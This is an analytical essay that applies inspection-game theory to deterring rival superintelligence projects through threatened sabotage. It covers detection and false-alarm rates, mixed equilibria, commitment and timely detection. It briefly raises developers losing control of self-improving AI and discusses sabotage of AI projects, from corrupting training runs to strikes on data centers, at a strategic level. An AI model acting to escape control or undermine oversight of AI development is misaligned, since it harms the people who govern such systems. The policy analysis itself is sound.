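# Deterring rival AI projects under noisy monitoring: what game theory says about false alarms, missed detections and private intelligence

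## Sabotage as a deterrent between rival AI projects

Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and national security specialists have begun to ask what happens if one country succeeds well before the others. One answer is that the others would not let it. In sabotage deterrence, a state that feared a rival's project could threaten to disable it, by hacking its data centers or in the extreme case by bombing them, and the threat might persuade the rival not to try. This works only if a state can tell whether its rival is racing (pushing, openly or in secret, for decisive AI capability) or holding back, and its evidence will often be poor. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have learned a good deal about deterrence with poor evidence,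 though mostly in work on arms inspections and price-fixing.

### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that when one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this has little reason to make the bid.

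Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody strikes a data center that merely serves consumers. The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems engineer their own successors instead of only assisting human researchers. A state that started a recursion might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. It might then neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, and promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no solace in American assurances. The developers might also lose control of what they had built, which would alarm even their allies. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent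 AI*, the MAIM authors' short version for general readers in TIME, asks readers to imagine, from the American side, that Beijing has overtaken the American labs and is close to building AI that improves itself.

The response follows what strategists call an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe moves that each leave the other side a chance to back down. The lowest rungs are espionage and covert sabotage, such as quietly corrupting a training run. Overt cyberattacks come next, then physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centers, and finally broader hostilities that reach beyond AI. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the proposal keeps kinetic attack as a last resort. They warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, missile strikes would be the only threat a state had left, a situation they call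 dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate such attacks. They treat states' readiness to make them as a fact, and call MAIM the default regime. The case for this rests on both motive and opportunity. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs guard their secrets loosely. Powerful states could block the supply chain for the best chips for months or years, and a country that stopped to fix all these weaknesses would lose time in the race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's program.

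In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states would deter one another through sabotage from the recommendation that governments try to make MAIM more stable, and estimates how likely the prediction is. China would have to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70 percent). It would then have to sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplied together, these give about a one in four chance. They are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is probably not the default outcome, so it seems safer to treat it as a possible arrangement whose conditions need working out.

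### Why it is not nuclear deterrence

MAIM differs from MAD, the doctrine its name recalls, in when a state acts. Under MAD, a state deters a nuclear attack by promising to retaliate after it. The attack is a discrete event, as Delaney notes, and a state whose missile submarines would survive it can wait until the warheads have landed. Hendrycks and Khoja describe their proposal as preemption, closer to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear efforts than to a retaliatory strike. States disrupt a project when they perceive an imminent threat in it. They cannot wait for proof, because the proof would be a finished superintelligence in a rival's hands, and by then sabotage might no longer be possible. The deterrer therefore has to judge unfinished work from outside.

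That is hard even for the developers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding software vulnerabilities. A model trained to program well will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that. Its abilities can then grow considerably after training, as developers tune it further and connect it to tools. A foreign government has to follow all this from a distance, partly through spies who must interpret what the developers believe about their own work. A careful rival can also advance in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack.

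The MIRI essay also defines some terms. To deter an action is to make it less attractive by attaching a bad consequence to it. The deterrer announces a red line and responds if someone crosses it, and others must believe that it has both the means and the will to respond. In deterrence by denial, the consequence is that the action will probably fail, whereas deterrence by punishment leaves the offender worse off even if the action succeeds. Nuclear retaliation is punishment. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are denial, and the threat of wider hostilities at the top is closer to punishment. Critics doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a determined project, which would make denial weak. MAIM's proponents think even delay and added cost would change a rival's plans.

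According to Barnett and Scher, nations must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one of them can secretly break out of the permitted level. The response window, *w*, is the time between the start of a secret race and the point at which a response comes too late. A breakout is a secret race that reaches a decisive position before the rival responds. Besides a long enough window, Barnett and Scher want good visibility into rival projects and the capacity to sabotage them. They therefore want security strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to observe the projects and interfere.

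### Racing, restraint and credible threats

Looking at the rivalry without sabotage helps show what a threat of sabotage has to achieve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in frontier AI, two states each choose to hold back or to race. Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff, a number for how much a state values that outcome. The table below gives the payoffs for the state that chooses the row; the rival's are the mirror image.

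| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **The state races** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

C is the payoff from mutual restraint, T from racing while the rival does nothing about it, R from mutual racing, and S from holding back while the rival races. To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to a state and strategic control another 4, which the two sides split evenly unless one races alone and takes it all. The assumed probability of a catastrophe, which destroys both values, is 10 percent if neither state races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and holding back lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore gives each state 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and racing while the rival does nothing gives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides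 the values for survival and control, so the figures are illustrations. The ranking of the payoffs matters more, with T highest, followed by C, R and S.

With that ranking, both states race. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3.2 from racing and 2.5 from restraint. If the rival races, it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from restraint. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no state gains by departing alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a state that stopped by itself would drop from 1.0 to 0.6, but mutual restraint is not, because a state that broke away would gain 0.7.

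The threat of sabotage lowers the expected value of T. A racer collects the full 3.2 only if its rival fails to notice in time, or notices and does nothing. If sabotage is likely and damaging enough to bring the expected payoff of racing below 2.5, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too. Gan proves that this second equilibrium persists under an agreement with paid monitoring, even when the monitoring is good enough to support cooperation. Two states that each expect the other to race will therefore still race, even with good detection.

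All this assumes that the rival believes the threat. In game theory, a threat is credible if the state that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. Gan models a milder response than sabotage, in which the state that has been holding back learns of the rival's secret advance and restarts its own program. That state must choose between racing, which yields R, and continuing to hold back, which yields S, so the threat is credible only if R exceeds S. In the table, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6, but the margin depends heavily on how dangerous a two-sided race is. With the other figures unchanged, a calculation from Gan's formula puts R below S once the risk of catastrophe in such a race passes about 53 percent. Gan reports a similar case in the paper's own scenario of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. There, the leader would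 at first rather wait than respond to a breakout, and no amount of monitoring would deter the rival.

A state considering sabotage compares S with whatever would follow an attack, including retaliation and perhaps war. If it would find the war worse than falling behind, its threat is not credible unless it can commit itself in advance to a response it would not choose when the time came. A plan that launched sabotage automatically on a warning would be such a commitment, but it would also launch sabotage on a mistaken warning.

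### Two errors, two kinds of signal

An alarm is a signal that a state reads as evidence that its rival is racing. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance of an alarm when the rival is racing, so the chance of a missed detection is 1 − *d*. The false-alarm probability, *f*, is the chance of an alarm when the rival is holding back.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an AI example of each error. In the false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. This mistake could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. In the missed detection, American spy agencies fail to notice that a Chinese lab is using a powerful new model architecture, and nobody responds until too late. The release of DeepSeek's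 R1 model in January 2025 makes the second example more plausible. The Chinese company had spent far less on R1 than American labs spent on comparable systems, and senior American policymakers professed surprise. DeepSeek was not hiding a race, but satellites and customs records are better for counting chips than for detecting a clever algorithm.

Reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that treats every large purchase of chips as a sign of racing will catch more races but also accuse more cloud providers, and if it demands stronger evidence, both *d* and *f* fall. Missed detections make racing more attractive because the racer may keep T, while false alarms make restraint less attractive because a state that may be sabotaged anyway can expect less than C. Even if *f* is small, the risk of a false alarm accumulates over time. If *f* were 5 percent a year, an invented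 figure, and each year were independent, a state that never raced would have a slightly better than even chance of setting off at least one alarm within 14 years.

It also matters whether both sides see the evidence. A public signal is one that all sides see and know that all have seen. If inspectors from both countries count the chips in a declared data center and give both governments the same report, each government can predict how the other will react to it. A private signal is one that only one side sees. Suppose an informant inside a lab tells a foreign intelligence service that a recursion has begun. The service can act on the tip but can hardly publish it without exposing the informant, so the country that then suffers a cyberattack may not know whether the attack is a response to something its own lab did or unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to move from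 private signals toward public ones. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not depend on espionage alone.

When a rivalry lasts for years, a state tempted to race has to weigh the immediate gain against worse relations later. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. At *δ* = 0.9, a payoff next period is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry within two years has, in effect, a low *δ*, so threats about the more distant future will do little to deter it.

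In Gan's game, findings are always true and public. Detection can fail, so *d* may be well below 1, but there are no false alarms, so *f* is zero. Real intelligence on AI projects can be false or private, and better detection alone does not solve the problem that false alarms create. If both states really are holding back, every alarm is false, and both governments can work that out. But a state that stops responding to alarms no longer deters anyone. The question is which values of *d* and *f*, which payoffs and which response windows would still lead two states to hold back, knowing that each will sometimes accuse the other wrongly and sometimes miss a real violation.

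## Inspection games: when an alarm justifies a strike

In the simplest version of the problem, two states meet once. The rival chooses whether to race or hold back. The deterrer sees only whether an alarm goes off, then chooses whether to sabotage the rival's AI project. Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied a close relative of this problem, the inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether someone is keeping a rule that they might gain by breaking. Most of that work concerns treaties, fares and smuggling. Applying it to AI sabotage extends the published results, and the payoffs below are illustrative.

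### If every alarm brings a strike

Suppose first that the deterrer always strikes after an alarm, and that alarms arrive early enough for a strike to matter. If no strike follows, the rival gets zero for holding back and G for racing. If the deterrer strikes, the rival gets −L whether or not it was racing, because a racer that is struck loses G.

A rival that races therefore keeps G with probability 1 − *d*, the chance of a missed detection, and loses L with probability *d*. A rival that holds back loses L with probability *f*, the chance of a false alarm. Holding back is at least as good as racing when −fL is no lower than (1 − d)G − dL, which rearranges to

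(1 − d)G ≤ (d − f)L

The left side is the gain a rival can expect from racing undetected. The right side is the extra damage it can expect because it raced. Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between *d* and *f*. A heavier strike can make up for a small gap, but no strike is heavy enough if alarms are as likely under restraint as under racing, because the rival is then struck just as often either way.

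With G = 10, L = 20 and *d* = 0.6, the left side is 4 and the right side is 20 × (0.6 − *f*), so the rival does at least as well by restraint only if *f* is at most 0.4. At *f* = 0.4, the deterrer would sabotage a rival that never raced in two of every five encounters. That rival would lose 8 per encounter on average, the same as if it had raced. A threat can therefore deter racing and still leave both sides much worse off than they would be with better intelligence.

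Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, proves a slightly more general condition for a state under a disarmament treaty. In that model, a false accusation harms the state less than a correct one, which makes restraint easier to sustain. The difference could be small for AI projects, since a strike on a data center destroys much the same equipment whatever the owner was using it for.

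If false alarms never happen, the condition reduces to a minimum detection probability of G/(G + L), which is one third with the numbers above. Gan finds a similar minimum, about 32 percent within the response window, for a pause with truthful findings. The two results are close because both use the same comparison. In Gan's game, racing in secret adds 0.7 to the payoff from mutual restraint and getting caught subtracts 1.5, so the minimum is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. If we extend Gan's game to include false alarms that occur 10 percent of the time and also subtract 1.5 from an innocent state's payoff, the required detection probability rises to about 39 percent. In a single encounter, a few false alarms therefore raise the required detection probability only modestly, provided that the deterrer strikes after every alarm.

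### Where to set the alarm

A government can partly choose its own *d* and *f*, because it decides how strong the evidence must be to count as an alarm. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes this choice with an identification curve, which engineers call a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the chance of a correct accusation against the chance of a false one for every possible threshold of evidence. The curve's shape depends only on the quality of the evidence, but the point a government picks on it also depends on what the government expects of the other side and how much it minds each kind of error.

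Officials have often described verification by its detection rate alone. In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, said that the intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90 percent of the time. O'Neill objects that an inspector can score perfectly on such a scale by declaring a violation every time. The detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* would then both equal 1, and a rival would gain nothing from restraint.

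To see how the threshold matters, suppose the deterrer watches four indicators of racing, such as chip purchases, electricity use, an informant's reports and a lab's sudden silence about its research. Each points to racing 60 percent of the time when the rival is racing and 20 percent of the time when it is not. These odds come from *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026), which uses them for four allied states voting on whether to retaliate for an attack. The paper's formula, which treats the votes as independent, gives the following results for the four indicators.

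| Indicators needed for an alarm | *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Does restraint pay (G = 10, L = 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Two | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Three | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Four | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.13 | No |

Aambø ranks thresholds by the difference *d* − *f*, a measure widely used to assess medical tests, and finds that two indicators are best. A deterrer that is sure to strike after every alarm would do better to wait for three. It would miss more than half of all races, but a rival would still have no reason to start one, and false alarms would fall from 18 percent to under 3 percent. Avenhaus argues more generally that an inspector that can credibly announce its alarm rate in advance does best with the lowest false-alarm rate at which the other side still gains nothing by cheating.

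These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the indicators err independently. Aambø concedes that real allies share intelligence and influence one another, and indicators of racing would often err together too. A commercial cloud service, for instance, needs both chips and electricity, so it could set off both indicators. False alarms from several indicators at once would therefore be more likely than the table shows.

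In the MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk. Suppose four rivals watch the same state, each as accurate as a single indicator and each ready to strike alone. The odds of a strike are then those in the first row, where one indicator is enough to raise the alarm. A racing state would almost certainly be struck, but a state that held back would also be struck 59 percent of the time, perhaps without knowing by whom. Proponents of MAIM count the number of watchful rivals as a source of stability, but if those rivals do not pool their evidence before acting, each additional rival also makes restraint less safe.

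Aambø's estimate of deterrence assumes that a peaceful state expects no harm from retaliation. Averaged over 13 invented sets of odds, a coalition that needs two votes out of four to retaliate would do so after 92 percent of attacks, and would retaliate by mistake 12 percent of the time. Aambø concludes that an attack is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least 11.5 times the harm from retaliation. Counting the risk of mistaken retaliation against a peaceful state lowers that threshold to 10 times. The correction is small here because the coalition detects attacks so well, and it grows as *f* approaches *d*.

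### Why the threat unravels

Now suppose that the deterrer decides what to do only after the alarm has gone off. Let B be its benefit from a justified strike, compared with leaving the race alone, and K its cost from a wrongful one. Before the alarm it thinks the rival is racing with probability *p*. Afterwards, by the standard rule for revising probabilities, the chance that the alarm is true is

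pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Striking is worthwhile only if this chance is at least K/(B + K), or one half when B and K are equal. If *d* is 0.6, *f* is 0.1 and the deterrer put the chance of a race at 5 percent before the alarm, the alarm raises it to only 24 percent. When racing is rare, most alarms are false even if the intelligence is fairly good. Statisticians call neglecting this the base-rate fallacy, and the same problem arises in medical screening for rare diseases.

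If deterrence succeeds, *p* falls to zero, and a deterrer that knows every alarm is false will not strike. The rival can work that out, so it races. But if the rival is certain to race, the deterrer will strike, and the rival would do better to hold back, so no pair of definite plans is stable. Avenhaus finds that in arms inspections, too, certain compliance is no longer an equilibrium once false alarms are possible. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) proves a comparable result for a state suspected of building a nuclear bomb. If the state refuses inspection, then in equilibrium it is never certain to hold back, and its enemy sometimes attacks when it has built nothing.

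That leaves a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts with a probability that makes the other indifferent between its options. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors earned back only about half of their cost in fines. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect nothing and the city would have no financial reason to employ them, but without inspectors many passengers would stop paying. In equilibrium, passengers dodge the fare just often enough for the fines to cover the inspectors' cost, and inspectors check just often enough for dodging to cost as much on average as a ticket.

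For sabotage, the deterrer is indifferent after an alarm when the expected benefit of a justified strike equals the expected cost of a wrongful one, so that pdB = (1 − p)fK. The rival therefore races with probability

p = fK / (fK + dB)

Avenhaus derives a formula of the same form for treaty violations. The rival's side of the equilibrium follows from the payoffs set out earlier. If the deterrer strikes after an alarm with probability *s*, racing yields (1 − ds)G − dsL and holding back yields −fsL. These are equal when

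s = G / (dG + (d − f)L)

With B = K, *f* = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the rival races with probability of about 0.14, and the deterrer strikes after an alarm with probability 0.625. If *f* drops to 0.02, the rival's probability of racing falls to about 0.03. The calculated strike probability is at most 1 exactly when the earlier condition, (1 − d)G ≤ (d − f)L, holds.

Governments do not decide at random whether to build superintelligence, and a mixed equilibrium does not require them to. In O'Neill's model, the inspecting state does not know how much the other side would gain by cheating. The other side cheats if its gain is large enough, so the probability of cheating reflects the inspecting state's uncertainty about that gain. A deterrer that puts the chance of a race at 14 percent may be facing a government that has firmly decided whether to race.

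In this equilibrium, after an alarm the chance that the rival is racing is always K/(B + K), because at any other value the deterrer would not be indifferent between striking and not striking. If B = K, half of all strikes hit a state that was not racing. Better intelligence makes strikes rarer but does not change that share. The deterrer strikes a state that is not racing in about 5 percent of encounters when *f* = 0.1, and in about 1 percent when *f* = 0.02.

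O'Neill wrote about this soon after the dispute over the Reagan administration's insistence on "unambiguous" evidence of Soviet treaty violations. In one worked example, an inspecting state replaces a poor indicator, which signals guilt in 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of innocent cases, with one that signals guilt in 76 percent and 10 percent. Cheating falls from 53 percent to 12 percent. Because the inspector knows that the other side now seldom dares to cheat, it is less sure of a violation when the new indicator signals guilt, putting the chance at 50 percent instead of 63. The new indicator is still clearly preferable. A government that demanded near certainty before acting on an alarm about a rival's AI project could be setting a standard that alarms are unlikely to meet when deterrence works well.

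With the poor indicator, O'Neill's inspector accuses after every signal of guilt and occasionally after a signal of innocence, since cheating is so common. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) finds the same pattern in military strikes. The stronger state has a spy system that errs equally often in both directions. If the system is accurate, the state never attacks after a reassuring report and only sometimes after an alarming one. If it is inaccurate, the state attacks after every alarming report and sometimes after a reassuring one. Biran and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy at which the behavior changes. When the rival can't jam the spy system, that formula is the single-encounter condition written in other payoffs. Poor intelligence therefore doesn't make a fearful deterrer cautious, because once the gap between *d*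 and *f* is too small for deterrence, racing becomes likely enough that the deterrer may attack on suspicion alone.

Better evidence does not reduce violations in every model, however. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved indicator is especially good at avoiding false accusations, and the inspector becomes more cautious to take advantage of this. The inspector's false-alarm probability drops from about 24 percent to 10 percent, while the chance of a correct accusation barely changes, from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. Cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, but both sides are better off. A deterrer whose main fear is an accidental war might also accept slightly more cheating in return for fewer false alarms.

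As Jelnov and colleagues point out, an inspector can usually audit a suspect and find out for certain before punishing anyone, whereas a state considering sabotage has to act while still unsure. A false alarm wastes a few hours of a tax office's time, but a state that strikes because of one may start a war. Any way to check an alarm first, such as a visit to the suspect data center, would prevent many wrongful strikes without weakening the response to real races.

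### Do heavier strikes reduce racing?

The formula for *p* contains neither G nor L. Doubling the damage from a strike, from 20 to 40, leaves the chance of a race at 14 percent, and the deterrer strikes after about 38 percent of alarms instead of 62.5 percent. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same point about law enforcement in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), which treats crime as a game between criminals and the police. Heavier penalties would make criminals hold back, so the police patrol less until crime is again just attractive enough, and the crime rate stays the same.

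In the sabotage game, the chance of a race depends on how the deterrer weighs its own errors. If a wrongful strike harms the deterrer half as much as before, that chance falls from 14 percent to about 8 percent, because the rival knows the deterrer will strike on weaker evidence. If the deterrer replaces a cyberattack with a missile strike, and a wrongful missile strike would harm it three times as much as a justified one would benefit it, the chance rises to one in three. Attacks at the top of the MAIM escalation ladder may therefore deter less than those at the bottom, even though they do more damage, because a government would hesitate longer before using them on doubtful evidence.

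A heavier strike might also delay the rival for longer, which would raise B, and then racing could fall. Similarly, in Avenhaus's fare-dodging model, a higher fine reduces dodging because the city collects the fine, which makes inspection more worthwhile. Tsebelis's result requires that the penalty matter only to the person penalized. Whether sabotage meets this condition depends on how much of the damage delays the rival, as the deterrer intends, and how much merely harms it.

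Tsebelis's critics focused on when the result holds. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, examined the counterintuitive results of such mixed equilibria but granted that Tsebelis's broader attack on policy analysis had survived earlier criticism. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They argue that even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the choices are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small enough. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one with more than two strategies, and got the same result in both.

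Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection about large changes also applies here. At *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and G = 10, the rival's loss from a strike, L, must be at least 8 to satisfy the single-encounter condition. A deterrer whose weapons do less damage cannot discourage racing, however reliably it uses them. Raising L from 5 to 10 matters because it crosses this threshold, but raising it from 20 to 40 has no effect.

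The result weakens further when evidence comes in degrees, as a calculation with the four indicators shows. Let B equal K and G equal 10. For any penalty L between about 12 and 68, the deterrer always strikes when all four indicators point to racing and sometimes when exactly three do, and the rival races about 7 percent of the time. If L rises above 68, the deterrer can ignore anything short of four indicators. Evidence that strong would justify a strike even against a rival that hardly ever raced, and the chance of a race falls to about 1 percent. The heavier penalty reduces racing because it lets the deterrer insist on better proof. Changes in L that don't alter the deterrer's standard of evidence leave the frequency of racing the same, as Tsebelis argues.

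O'Neill proves a related result about the difficulty or expense of cheating itself, which a cheater bears whether or not it is caught. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators doubted that it was a test because the rough ocean there made testing awkward, but an awkward place might also appeal to a state that wanted to avoid suspicion. In O'Neill's model, the first effect always outweighs the second, so making cheating harder or more expensive makes it less likely, and the observer should demand more evidence before accusing. By this argument, measures that made a secret AI project more expensive to run, such as controls that forced it to use scattered or inferior chips, would reduce racing even if they did not improve detection. This effect is absent from the simple two-choice game because the deterrer there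 knows G exactly.

### A deterrer that can commit

Inspection games grew out of the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. The talks had stalled over how many inspections each side could make in a year, with the Americans demanding seven and the Soviets offering three. In a study for the RAND Corporation, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections when there are more suspicious events, such as tremors that might be underground explosions, than it can inspect. If the inspector uses its last inspection on an earthquake, the other side can then test a bomb without being inspected.

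In a small example with invented payoffs, an inspector has one inspection left for two events. A violation is worth 1 to the violator and −1 to the inspector if it escapes inspection, and the reverse if the inspector catches it. If there is no violation, both get zero. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first event with probability one third, and otherwise to keep the inspection for the second. Opportunities for sabotage may be similarly scarce. A secret way into a rival's computers may not work again after its first use, so a deterrer that used it on a false alarm could have nothing ready when a race began.

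Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe Dresher's game as zero-sum: whatever one side gains the other loses, so the inspector gains nothing by announcing its plan. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption. A state that gets caught and the inspector that catches it may both be worse off than if nobody had cheated. Maschler also let the inspector announce in advance the probabilities with which it would inspect. The other side could not openly threaten to cheat in response, because it had already promised to comply. The inspector therefore does better with the announcement than without it.

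In the sabotage game, a deterrer that cannot commit strikes after 62.5 percent of alarms, and the rival races 14 percent of the time. At that strike probability the rival is indifferent between racing and holding back, so if the deterrer could bind itself to strike after slightly more than 62.5 percent of alarms, the rival would always hold back. If B = K and the deterrer loses at least K from an unchecked race, commitment reduces its expected loss per encounter from at least 0.14K to about 0.06K, and the remaining loss comes entirely from strikes on a rival that had done nothing. Commitment barely changes how often the deterrer strikes after an alarm, and the loss falls because the rival stops racing. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a similar result for inspections over time, showing that an inspector that commits to the same randomized schedule it would have used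 anyway can obtain full compliance for as long as inspections remain.

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the field that grew from this work, including its uses in auditing and environmental regulation. They treat inspection as a statistical test against an opponent who takes the test into account when choosing how to act. An inspector can often induce legal behavior by announcing its test first, which they call inspector leadership. Setting the alarm threshold at three indicators in the earlier example is leadership of this kind.

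A deterrer that commits to a strike rate also needs a safety margin. The figure of 62.5 percent assumes that it knows how much the rival stands to gain. If racing were worth 15 to the rival instead of 10, the deterrer would have to strike after 79 percent of alarms, and a promise based on the lower figure would not deter the rival. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studies treaties in which the evidence is noisy and one side is unsure of the other's payoffs, and mentions "excess deterrence" as one rough way to allow for that uncertainty. The uncertainty is unusually large for AI, since nobody knows what a lead in superintelligence would be worth, and a wide margin means more strikes on innocent projects.

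Making the commitment believable is a harder problem. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks what can sustain an arms agreement without an outside enforcer, which rival AI powers also lack. He finds several paradoxes, including that states use a better verification technology less often. O'Neill doubts that states could bind themselves as Maschler's inspector does. The committed state has to accuse even when it does not believe the other side has cheated and expects to gain by staying silent, and a sensible government would not do that unless forced. O'Neill therefore thinks it safer not to assume such commitments unless the analyst can identify a mechanism behind them.

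That advice applies more strongly to sabotage than to treaty inspections. A treaty inspector's mistaken accusation causes some embarrassment and a second visit, so an agency with standing rules can plausibly follow them every time. A government that had successfully deterred its rival would know, at each alarm, that an attack would damage an almost certainly harmless project and might start a war. It would want to make an exception. The rival would expect it to, unless the two sides anticipated many further encounters and the deterrer had a reputation to protect.

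A commitment to strike is easier to believe when keeping it does the deterrer little harm, which favors the mildest sabotage that still satisfies the single-encounter condition. At *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, that means lowering the rival's payoff by 8, less than half of the 20 assumed so far. A corrupted training run might do that much damage, and a government could accept causing it by mistake far more easily than bombing a data center by mistake. But a loss of exactly 8 deters the rival only if the deterrer strikes after every alarm.

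## Detecting a secret race in time

The inspection games above assume that an alarm comes early enough for a strike to matter. Suppose a satellite reveals a rival's hidden data center eleven months after the rival began racing there. If the rival needs a year to reach a decisive position, the deterrer has a month left to act. If the rival needed only nine months, the breakout has already succeeded, and the satellite picture counts as a missed detection. The detection probability *d* is therefore defined only relative to a deadline, which for a secret race is the end of the response window, *w*.

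### Early detection and timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have worked with deadlines for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims at "timely detection" and hopes to deter states "by the risk of early detection". *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) developed a statistical theory of verification that covers both the timeliness of inspections and the probability of detection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that the agency's two phrases lead to different games. If the inspector wants early detection, a violation does more harm the longer it lasts, so finding it a month sooner is always worth something. If the inspector wants timely detection, there is a critical time after which detection is worth no more than missing the violation altogether.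 The IAEA bases its critical times on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. They range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, studied a site operator who can wait for an inspection to end before deciding whether to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger give the average delay before detection when both sides play optimally. If inspections never err and a thorough check at the end of the year finds everything, the average delay is six months with one inspection during the year, four months with two and three months with three. If the operator has to settle on a plan at the start of the year, without seeing when inspections happen, the average delay with one inspection is 4.4 months instead of six. That is a point in favor of remote surveillance, which a rival cannot watch the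 way it can watch a visiting team.

Missed detections lengthen the delay. For ten sites, ten inspections a year and a 60 percent chance that an inspection catches a violation at the site it visits, a formula from the same book gives an average delay of 7.5 months. Twenty inspections a year reduce that to about 5.5 months. The inspector can announce the dates, provided that nobody learns which site is next.

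False alarms weaken deterrence here in a way the single encounter did not show. An operator who complies risks a false accusation at the inspection, while one who cheats from the start cannot be falsely accused. Suppose an operator gains 1 for each month of undetected cheating, loses 8 if caught and loses 7 if falsely accused. With one inspection a year and *d* = 0.6, Avenhaus and Krieger's condition for compliance holds only if the false-alarm probability *f* is below about 11 percent.

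The critical-time version is closer to a race for superintelligence. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over several periods, each as long as the critical time. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and that, as in the previous section, the rival gains 10 from undetected racing and loses 20 if detected in time. If false alarms never happen, the inspector should choose either period with equal probability, and deterrence requires the detection probability *d* to exceed two thirds, compared with one third when every period is inspected. If *d* is 0.7 and the rival loses 8 from a false accusation, deterrence fails once the false-alarm probability *f* passes about 8 percent. A deterrer whose intelligence covers only half of the dangerous periods therefore needs much better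 evidence in the periods it covers.

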